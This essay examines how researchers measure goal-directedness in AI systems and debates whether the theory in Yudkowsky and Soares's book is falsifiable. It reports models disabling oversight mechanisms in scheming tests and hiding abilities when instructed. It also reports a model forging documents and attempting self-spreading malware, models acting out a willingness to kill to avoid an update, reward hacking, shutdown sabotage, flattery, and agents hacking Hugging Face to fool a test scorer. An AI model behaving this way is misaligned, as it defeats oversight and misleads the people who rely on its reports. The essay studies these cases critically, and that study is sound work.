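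Some of the assumptions are easy to justify. If a chess program calculated its chance of winning after each possible move and always played the move with the lowest, we would say that it wanted to lose, not that it wanted to win and chose badly, because having a goal partly means tending to act for it. This is close to Davidson's view of belief and desire, and it rules out the second row of the table without an experiment. Intermediate cases are harder. When a smoker who says she wants to quit lights another cigarette, it may be a lapse or a sign that she would rather smoke. If a chess program loses one game in ten to weak players, it may be making mistakes or letting them win, and we cannot tell which from the meaning of "goal".

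The problem is easier if researchers already know the goal. Levine agrees that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. But he also describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that do nearly as well as possible however researchers alter their surroundings. If researchers know such an agent's goal, they can work out its beliefs about cause and effect from its choices.

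His example is an agent that chooses between two drugs. Suppose its only goal is to cure patients, and that one drug works only on people with a certain gene and the other only on people without it. Researchers tell the agent what share of patients have the gene, and gradually raise that share. If the agent switches to the first drug when the share passes 40%, it must expect that drug to cure carriers 1.5 times as often as the other drug cures non-carriers, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1. But if the agent also cares about the price of the drugs, this calculation gives the wrong ratio.

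### A score for a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. The measure is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a stated goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can tell where it is. Someone who thinks the mouse chooses at random gives each move a probability of ½. Someone who thinks it is after the cheese gives the move towards the cheese some probability *m*. Mice that make mistakes can still have goals, so MacDermott and colleagues let *m* take whatever value predicts best. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, its score is

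*p* log<sub>2</sub> *m* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*) + 1

The first two terms are the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what the mouse did. The 1 comes from subtracting log<sub>2</sub> ½, which is the same figure for random choice. The best value of *m* is *p* itself, which gives these scores:

| Moves towards the cheese | Calculation | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
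| 50% | 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) + 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 × (−0.322) + 0.2 × (−2.322) + 1 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 1 × 0 + 1 | 1 |

The paper gives 0.19 and 0.69 for the last two mice because it uses natural logarithms. For more complicated systems, the researchers consider every level of success and take the most random behaviour that would reach it, so they assume nothing about the system except how well it reaches the goal.

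The score measures evidence. Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese in eight trials out of ten. That record is about seven times as probable if the mouse has an 80% chance of going there on each trial as if it chooses at random. This ratio slightly overstates the evidence, because we picked the 80% after seeing the record.

A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese because it finds the cheese only half the time. The same mouse scores 1 for the goal of being on the left. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 for the goal of getting it, because MacDermott and colleagues measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They suggest adding a minus sign if one wants to treat avoiding something as the opposite of pursuing it.

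Goals that are easy to reach produce low scores. In a simulation, an agent had to cross a grid of 40 squares to a goal without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. When the researchers enlarged the goal area, an agent that acted perfectly scored lower for reaching it, because more of its possible actions would also have succeeded.

Scores also depend on which goals the researchers consider. If a goal can consist of the system's own actions, then anything that always does the same thing in the same situation, such as Shah's twitching agent, can get the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals that concern results in the world. They see little point in asking whether a language model has the goal of writing the text that it writes. A score may also be misleadingly low if the researchers never consider the system's actual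 goal.

### Whether the score measures anything in the mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. If there is no cheese, they say, nothing a mouse does can bring it closer to any, so wandering at random is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other, and every mouse scores 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. This describes the measure correctly but is a weak objection, because a hungry mouse in an empty cage may want cheese as much as any other mouse. An empty cage cannot show which mice want cheese, so the remedy is to test them in a different one. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that there is none.

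Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how specifically we should describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or to stop other mice from having it. The mouse would run to the cheese with any of these goals. Researchers can tell some of them apart by replacing the cheese with bread, or by feeding the mouse first. However many tests they run, someone can still think of a more specific goal that fits all the results so far. But every hypothesis has this problem, and even our measurements of gravity are compatible with a law that will change next year.

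Their example of two mice raises a more serious problem. Suppose the mice are competing for one piece of cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The other may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure treats everything around the agent as following fixed probabilities, so it does not apply directly. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but they need to assume whether the mice are cooperating and what each one knows, and the calculations grow very quickly with the number of possible moves. Because AI systems deal with people and with each other, this problem limits where researchers can use the measure, though it does not show that the mice have no goals.

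Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a system fits the model somebody is using to describe it. This is right, but it does not make claims about goals untestable. Speed is relative too. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and may be moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Once we say whether we mean relative to the seat or the track, we can measure her speed and find that we guessed wrong. Similarly, once researchers have said which goal they mean, which results they will count and what they are comparing it with, someone who predicted that a mouse would score 1 may find that it scores 0. Nobody can test the bare claim that a system "has goals" if the people who make it will not say what they are comparing it with.

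The comparison with speed is imperfect because physicists can convert a speed relative to the train into a speed relative to the track, but no rule converts a mouse's score for one goal into its score for another. This matters most when two goals predict the same behaviour in every test so far but different behaviour later. For example, a mouse raised in cages where the cheese was always under a lamp may be pursuing the lamp, but it will get a perfect score for pursuing cheese until someone moves the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that real goals might be the ones that still predict behaviour after researchers change the surroundings.

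Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe how AI systems behave in realistic simulations than look for goals inside them. Researchers would still have to decide which situations to simulate, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that people may use these systems in ways that nobody has simulated. They do not object to scores as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions.

### Whether a system does its best

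A low score can also come from a lack of ability. A mouse with a blocked nose may go the wrong way however much it wants the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort by first measuring what each model could do. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its resources and abilities for a given goal:

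goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choice) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of random choice)

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from three, four or five blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were typically off by about a tenth. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block when that was its only task. They then simulated 10,000 towers to see how tall they would be if the model estimated every block that accurately. The model's score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it would make by fully using its ability. If towers of random blocks average 15 centimetres, towers that make full use of the model's ability average 17, and its actual towers average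 16.5, its score is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75.

In the other three tasks, the model had to arrange blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, it only had to state its plan. In another, it had to build the towers while one action in five went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. In the hardest, it also had to measure the blocks. Everitt and colleagues ran each of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each combination of task and number of blocks in March and April 2025.

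Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but didn't. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. Models did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not bring them near their full ability.

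The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked in a similar order when the researchers knocked down a tower and watched how far each model rebuilt it. This is some evidence that the scores reflect something about the models and not just how the researchers described each task, because the order could easily have differed between tasks.

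It is less certain what these scores reflect. Companies may train models to be brief and finish quickly, so a model that measures each block once may be pursuing another goal rather than neglecting this one. Everitt and colleagues say they measured only how far models pursue the goal in their instructions. They also had to assume that models try harder on the small tasks than on the large ones. If a model held back equally on both, the researchers would underestimate its abilities and might give it a perfect score. A score above 1 would reveal the underestimate, but only if the model did better on the large task. The method is therefore of little use against a model that consistently hides what it can do. The study also leaves out models that reason at length before they answer, because the ones the researchers tried kept inventing the results of their own actions.

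### Looking inside the system

If a system's behaviour doesn't settle what its goals are, researchers can examine its internal workings. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will help. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to identify each network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, since networks with very different weights can do the same job. But the experiment shows only that weights are hard to read. Each network had learned one of the tasks, and giving it a few examples to sort would probably have revealed which.

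Researchers usually look at activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal on a square grid with walls, moving one step at a time, with the whole grid shown to it as text.

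The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 79% of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training that keys help people get further in games. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too, because the detours could come from a weak preference for keys or from a mistake about how to reach the goal.

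Arghal and colleagues then trained a small second network, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's internal map of the goal, the walls and its own position from its activations. The reconstructed maps got roughly 70 to 75% of the squares right, and usually placed the goal and the model within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on these maps. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate internal map and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

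This is a promising way to separate goals from beliefs, but the evidence is weaker than the 58% suggests. Some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by luck, since there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good. Across all moves, the real grid predicted the model's choices about 87% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the maps. If the maps showed what the model believed, they should have predicted its moves better than the real grid did. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the maps did worse because they gave only one position for the model and one for the goal, when the model was unsure of both. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But if a move counts as right when it fits any of the candidates, allowing more of them will raise the figure whatever the model believes.

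To show that the map guides the moves, researchers would have to change the map and see the moves change, which is what List's condition about causes requires. Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. The replacements changed the moves only when made in every layer at once, and only at particular points in the text. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the kind of place where the probe had read the map, had no effect. The probe may have been reading information that the model does not use at that point.

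### Signing apes and scheming machines

Disputes about the goals of AI systems are sharpest in research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people do not want a system to have. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. By 1978 many researchers thought they would soon be able to talk with apes.

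Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had also hoped that apes could learn language. When he studied videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, much as the owner of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, had shown the horse when to stop tapping its hoof. Nim's most famous long "sentence" consisted of 16 signs that asked repeatedly for an orange, in no particular order. Terrace suggested that apes had learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted. After he published his results, most funding for the research ended.

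Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that researchers studying language in apes went wrong partly because they wanted so much to succeed. The researchers also relied on striking anecdotes, made few comparisons and never said clearly what would count as language. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan, she may have been inventing a name for it, or she may have been signing for the water and the bird separately. One episode isn't enough to tell which, and nobody had worked out how often random signing would produce something equally impressive.

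A claim that an AI system is scheming combines several claims. It may mean that the system has goals its developers do not share, pursues them without being told to, hides them because it knows people would object, and knows that people can retrain it. Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to answer questions wrongly if the right answers might be dangerous, and compared it with a model that had ordinary instructions. The comparison showed that a model can hide what it knows when instructed to, but not that models tend to do so without instruction.

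In another experiment, researchers gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them to achieve it "at all costs". They then gave the models information showing that their developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism to achieve their goal. This could be scheming, but it could also be obedience to an emphatic instruction. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could give one control group the same goal without the emphatic words, and tell another that the developers shared the goal, so that disabling the mechanism would gain nothing.

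Researchers often support claims about an AI system's goals with the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Summerfield and colleagues point out that experts disagree about whether this text shows how the model reaches its answer. In one study, models frequently changed their answers after seeing a hint, but mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30% of those cases. A model's written reasoning is roughly the same kind of evidence as a person's explanation of why she did something, and Nisbett and Wilson found that such explanations can be wrong.

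Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence on whether AI systems are scheming because they take the danger seriously. They ask for suitable controls, clearer theories, less reliance on anecdotes and no unwarranted talk of what models think or want. On Dennett's view, talk of thoughts and wants is warranted when it helps us predict what a system will do. But the hypothesis that a model is scheming has to predict its behaviour better than the hypothesis that it is following its instructions or continuing a familiar kind of story. Predicting better than random choice is not enough, since few people think these models disable oversight mechanisms at random.

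AI researchers are much better placed to find out what a system's goals are than the Gardners were with Washoe, the chimpanzee they taught sign language. They can run the same model thousands of times and change one sentence of its instructions. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Levine writes that they had adopted this goal from another AI agent, not from a human. Investigators could test that explanation by running the agents again on a sealed copy of the site, with and without the other agent's messages.

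## Whether a theory of future AI agents must make predictions about present ones

Some of the boldest claims about the goals of AI concern systems that nobody has built, which investigators can't rerun. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI system that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Two months later, critics objected that no observation of today's systems could count against this theory.

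### How training gives a system goals

Engineers train a large language model by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each of the network's billions of adjustable numbers in whatever direction would have made its output score a little better. This procedure selects for behaviour that scores well, without anyone writing a goal into the model. Yudkowsky and Soares think many different sets of drives would produce such behaviour during training. They expect the model's drives to be complicated and strange, and to match what its developers wanted only under familiar conditions.

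Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people came to want sex and rich food rather than copies of their genes. For most of human history those wants led to children anyway. Then people invented birth control, and birth rates fell sharply. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar change when an AI system gains abilities and options it lacked in training. They think it would pursue its own ends in ways nobody foresaw and kill everyone as a side effect.

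Yudkowsky and Soares accept that current chatbots are helpful to most people most of the time, but this does not reassure them. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the book's website, they argue that companies repeatedly train chatbots to sound friendly, so a chatbot would sound friendly whatever its underlying drives. A model can likewise play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the same site, they describe a language model as something that switches between personas, and ask which drives choose the persona. ChatGPT, for example, will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and has then encouraged them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look for evidence in strange or high-pressure situations, where a system that wants to help might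 act differently from one whose drives only happen to produce helpful behavior.

They add that lessons from chatbots may not apply to a superintelligence at all, since it might rewrite itself or be built with a new method. But if the two kinds of system are that different, a chatbot's bad behaviour is as poor a guide to superintelligence as its good behaviour, so the caveat undermines their own evidence as much as anyone else's. Their point about friendliness is better because it is narrower. They discount only good behaviour in ordinary conversation, which companies trained for, so good behaviour under pressure would still be evidence against their view.

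### The charge

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask for a theory of training with some support from existing systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of a murderous superintelligence. But if the theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave well, and then said that their theory had been compatible with both all along, which would be accommodation rather than prediction.

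The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI systems and aims to automate human work. They would lose a great deal if governments followed the book's advice to stop the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares have spent much of their careers arguing for the opposite conclusion. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments carefully, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

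The essay compares a friendly chatbot with a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. She may be generous, or she may be planning to poison everyone. Someone could argue that most possible goals that involve sharing cookies are not generous. We rightly dismiss the suspicion of poisoning unless we have specific evidence that she wants to kill her colleagues. The comparison works against anyone who treats a bare possibility as evidence, but it is less reassuring about AI. We trust the coworker largely because so many people have brought cookies to work and hardly any of them were poisoners, whereas nobody has seen how even one superintelligence turns out.

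Barnett and colleagues also argue that people use AI systems millions of times a day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone, though the theory "would most naturally predict" such plots. In a line-by-line reply, the LessWrong user S.K. argues that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so it would gain nothing by trying. That is a fair reading of the theory, which concerns what a system will do once it can win. But it also means that many more years of peaceful behavior by weak systems would not count against the theory, which is the critics' complaint.

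Barnett and his co-founders have their own theory of training. They think gradient descent is more like a child's learning than like evolution, because it adjusts every connection in the network directly, while evolution can shape a brain only through genes, which contain nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime. They argue that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably come to condemn it too, so "you do get what you train for". S.K. replies that plenty of people brought up to condemn extramarital sex have had it anyway. Both examples are fair, and they suggest that upbringing may shape what people say is wrong more reliably than what they do.

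### Six cases and two readings

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence about present systems. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists six kinds of misbehaviour that, they claim, look just as their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and his co-founders answer that all six are distinctly human. They spell out the parallel only for antisemitism, by pointing out that Hitler was a real person, but the others are easy to supply:

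| Case | What happened | A human parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, early version | In tests it lied about its goals, forged legal documents, tried to write self-spreading malware and left itself notes | An employee who schemes to keep his job |
| Ten models in a scenario invented by Anthropic | Nine acted out a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update | Killing to save oneself |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | It faked its way past tests of its code, apologised when a user caught it, and did it again | A student who cheats |
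| Grok | It praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler" | Hitler |
| ChatGPT after an update | It flattered users excessively | A courtier |
| Several chatbots | They fed users' delusions, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide | A cult leader |

These cases do little to decide between the two theories, because neither side defines what would count as alien or human. A model that learned to write from human text will probably misbehave in ways that people have written about, whatever is driving it, so human-looking misbehavior is compatible with alien drives. People have also done so many strange things that a defender of "human drives" could find a precedent for almost anything.

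OpenAI did not want its model to flatter users, so Yudkowsky and Soares can cite the flattery as a gap between what developers intend and what they get. But people like flattery, and S.K. suggests that training rewarded the model for earning their approval. If so, the flattery matched the company's training but not its intentions, and both sides are right.

Some behaviour the critics do not discuss is harder to describe as human. When two language models talk to each other for long enough, the conversation can turn into gibberish. One version of Claude, playing Minecraft, kept walling other players into a small box to protect them. S.K. adds the fascination with spirals that GPT-4o and some Claude models have shown. These are better candidates for alien drives than Grok's antisemitism, though they may not be drives at all. If two models each tend to agree and elaborate a little, their conversation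 may become very odd without either model having a drive toward that.

The essay objects to evidence from jailbreaks, which are inputs that people design to make a model break its rules, on the grounds that nobody will be choosing a superintelligence's inputs to trick it. But S.K. points out that nobody had to jailbreak Grok. An employee of xAI, which makes Grok, had reportedly told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them.

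A better-controlled experiment can also change how we interpret a striking case. Palisade Research reported that some models had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, and cited a 2008 prediction of such behaviour. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, investigated and found that the models were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do.

Finding human drives in all six cases would not be very comforting. Barnett and his co-founders reason that if we would accept superintelligent humans, we should accept AI systems that are morally similar to humans. S.K. answers that making such systems safe might then be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism. Finding alien drives would not prove that disaster is certain, either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that systems with alien motives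 might still be reliable enough to use, though he thinks depending on that would be extremely dangerous once they are smarter than people.

### End points and paths

Yudkowsky had answered the charge of unfalsifiability before the book came out, saying that end points are often easier to predict than the steps towards them. Defenders on the forums have given many examples. Anyone can predict that Stockfish, a chess program, will beat a human, even though nobody can predict its moves. Nobody can tell when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2<sup>60</sup>, or about one in a billion billion.

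Barnett replied in a forum comment that these predictions are safe because we have good independent reasons to trust them. We know how such atoms behave, and chess has fixed rules under which one side's win is the other's loss. He sees no comparable reason to think advanced AI must lead to one particular outcome, let alone to everyone's death. Another commenter said that people who can predict an end point can usually predict something on the way there. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the earth can say where it will appear in the sky next week, even if she can't say what colour it is.

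The examples of the atom and the chess program support this commenter's view. The half-life that makes a single atom's decay nearly certain within an hour also implies that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute, which a chemist can check today. Stockfish's programmers could watch it beat weak players before it met strong ones. So Yudkowsky is right that a theory can predict the end without predicting every step, but we trust such a prediction mostly because people have already checked the theory's other predictions.

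One exception is the guess that humans could build flying machines. People made it centuries before anyone built one, because birds can fly, and they had no idea what the machines would look like. That argument shows that flight is possible, but it could not have shown that the first passengers would probably die, which is closer to the kind of claim that Yudkowsky and Soares make.

### Testable against what?

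Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who shares many of their fears, argued in forum comments that critics misuse the word "unfalsifiable". He said that a theory can be tested only against another theory that leads us to expect different evidence. His example came from a cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. Someone who warns that the fire will kill the dog also expects the room to get hotter. That is a risky prediction if the rival view is that the fire will go out, but it doesn't test the warning against the view that the fire will grow and the dog will survive.

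Kokotajlo believes that people who feared AI have already been proved right in their dispute with those who said that general AI would not arrive in our lifetimes, or that it would be a tool and not an agent. He accepts that the evidence does not yet decide between the people who feared AI and those who expected capable agents and think they will turn out well. But if these two theories agree about the present, the optimists' theory is as untested as the pessimists'.

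Another commenter objected that falsifiability in the usual sense is not symmetric, because it depends on what a theory rules out and not on its rivals. The objection is correct, but Kokotajlo's account also counts vagueness against a theory. If one theory predicts a blue sky and another is compatible with any colour, a blue sky is evidence for the first over the second. His account also fits the way economists calculate the power of a test, which they can do only against a stated alternative.

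How much an observation should change our confidence in a theory depends on how probable it was under that theory and under its rivals. Suppose someone thinks two theories equally likely, and laboratories then catch a model cheating on its tests. If the probability of this was 0.6 under the first theory and 0.5 under the second, she should multiply the odds by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, which raises her confidence in the first theory from 50% to about 55%. If the probability under the second theory was only 0.05, she should multiply the odds by 12, which raises her confidence to 92%. It would take about 14 independent observations of the weaker kind to have the same effect as one of the stronger kind. Yudkowsky and Soares's six cases are probably not independent, since several come from the same companies and similar training.

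The stronger test is also riskier for the first theory. The probability that no model would cheat was 0.4 under that theory and 0.95 under its rival, so that result would have lowered her confidence in the first theory to 30%. In the weaker test, it would have lowered her confidence only to 44%.

When the evidence fits two theories equally well, people keep their initial estimates of how likely each one is. Barnett starts from the history of technology, in which new inventions have mostly turned out well, and puts the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%. Many of his opponents start from the view that building something more powerful than us, with different goals, is obviously dangerous. Both starting points are reasonable, which helps explain why years of argument about chatbots have changed so few minds.

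But Barnett has a good answer to Kokotajlo. Barnett says that several people at Yudkowsky's institute seem to put the chance of catastrophe above 80% unless the world pauses AI development. He argues that anyone whose understanding of AI justifies such confidence should be able to use that understanding to predict something new before the catastrophe. The symmetry of testing does not answer this argument, because a person needs special insight to be nearly certain how AI will turn out, but not to say that she doesn't know.

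Under probability theory, if an observation should raise our confidence in a theory, then failing to make that observation should lower it, as in the example. If Yudkowsky and Soares base their confidence entirely on theoretical argument, present systems need not bear on it, and they should not cite the six cases as support. They should be able to say which behaviour would have counted against the theory if the six cases do support it. They come close to saying this when they write that edge cases distinguish a system that deeply wants to help from one that doesn't. Good behaviour in edge cases should then have lowered their confidence, but they have not said how much of it they would need to see.

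### What the agents wanted

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an edge case. OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit software flaws, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined why. Two of them worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning, with a lot of help from AI models.

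Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's first account, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that they were trying to steal solutions to the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Because of a mistake in the test, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers and reject any they had not earned. Greenblatt's (2026) summary adds that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

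Before the attack, Yudkowsky and Soares had written that people should watch how AI systems behave in strange, high-pressure situations. The agents were in such a situation, an impossible task, when they did something their developers had not intended. Barnett and his co-founders had also written that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The attack was reward hacking on a huge scale. Each side can therefore claim to have predicted the attack in general terms, but neither had published a probability for anything like it.

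METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gave better grounds to expect it than either theory did. The report had already found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to complete the tasks or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. Someone who had read the report and knew no theory would have expected more cheating and no bid for power, which fits the motives the investigators found in July.

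The motives fit the critics' theory slightly better than their opponents'. The agents' goal was a passing score, which is very close to what training rewards, so it was hardly alien or unpredictable. But some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others. It is not obvious why training would have rewarded that, and neither side had predicted it. A LessWrong moderator commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wrote that such behaviour had been predicted long ago, but then added that this was true only "in the macro" and that he had not foreseen the details.

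Barnett and his co-founders had cited the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence that AI systems become more controllable as companies find and fix problems. The agents in the July incident were newer and more capable than GPT-5, and METR had reported the same kind of misbehaviour, on a smaller scale, only weeks before. Such an incident is less likely if correction is working well, so it counts against their claim, although one incident does not reverse a trend and most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI had not released.

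The investigators could not determine how training produced these motives, which is the question that matters most to the dispute. OpenAI had limited their investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and they had no access to the main model involved. They also relied on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect the agents' actual motives. Some readers on LessWrong blamed the impossible tasks, since training or testing a model on tasks it cannot do is a well-known way to make it cheat. If the attacks would not have happened with solvable tasks, the critics can treat the episode as an ordinary engineering fault. METR has since asked companies to let independent researchers investigate how training and deployment produce the motives behind such incidents.

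### Whether correction keeps up

The critics' thesis needs the same scrutiny. They hold that companies can make AI safe as engineers made cars and aeroplanes safe, by releasing successive versions and correcting what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that those ideas must then work the first time on a system that could. Barnett and his co-founders see no sharp line between the two kinds of system. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off, yet could not conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which people can still notice and fix problems.

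As it stands, this thesis is no easier to refute than the book's. It is compatible with nothing going wrong, which would mean correction had worked, and with any failure people survive, which would give them a problem to correct. Only a catastrophe would clearly refute it. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is weak evidence for it, partly because GPT-1 could hardly follow instructions, and partly because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to produce good behaviour on the surface.

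Both sides could make their theories testable now by predicting what a particular course of training will do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mature system's preferences are practically impossible to predict, while their critics say that training and behaviour are closely linked. Researchers could give forecasters a full description of how a company will train a model and, before anyone runs it, ask them to predict what it will do in a hundred unusual situations. Measures of goal-directedness could help score the results. If the forecasters did well, and kept doing well as models became more capable, that would count heavily against the book's account of training. If they did no better than people who knew nothing about the training, that would count heavily against the critics.

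Another test would check whether corrections carry over to other kinds of tasks. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of hard tasks, and after its developers correct it, on only 2% of tasks like those they used. Independent researchers then try it on hard tasks of a kind the developers never saw. The rate there should also be low, perhaps 3 or 4%, if the critics are right, but much closer to 30% if training mostly improves surface behavior. One such result might be a fluke, so the test would have to cover many corrections and several generations of models.

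By June 2026, METR had not observed agents outside artificial scenarios taking serious steps to gain lasting power that their tasks did not call for. This is the observation that would help Yudkowsky and Soares most. The critics' theory makes such behavior very unlikely, so even a few clear cases would greatly shift the odds. Its absence is harder to interpret, since S.K. can say that today's systems are too weak to benefit from seeking power, and others may say that later ones will be clever enough to hide it. Each excuse is plausible for some systems. But if Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory is compatible with the current lack of power-seeking, they should also say how capable a system would have to be before its failure to seek power counted against the theory.

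## How to tell a testable framework from an untestable vision

Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics each started from a general picture of what training does to an AI system, and neither side has yet turned its picture into predictions that could fail. Most theories start from such a picture, which the economist Joseph Schumpeter called a vision. *Schumpeter's 'Vision' as Filter for his Evaluation of other Economists' Visions* (Maneschi, 2000) quotes his definition of a vision as a "preanalytic cognitive act" that supplies the raw material for analysis. For example, before Freud could ask why people forget names and misspeak, he had to suspect that these slips had something in common and were worth explaining.

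Schumpeter wavered on whether a vision comes before all analysis. In a 1949 essay, which First Things' *Schumpeter on Ideology* quotes, he said it does not, because it takes some analysis to see that facts are related. He also thought that visions let bias into science, because people sincerely see themselves and their group as they would like to be, and build their theories on what they see. He still wanted scientists to keep their visions, since nobody would start anything new without them.

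Thomas Sowell, another economist, took up the term in a 1987 book about political disagreement. He describes a vision as a sense of what causes what, more like a hunch than a theory. His two main examples are views of human agency. Adam Smith thought people were incurably self-centred. He wrote that a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would lie awake tonight, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Smith concluded that societies must get good conduct out of people as they are, through incentives and a sense of honour. William Godwin, in 1793, argued that people could learn to benefit others on purpose.

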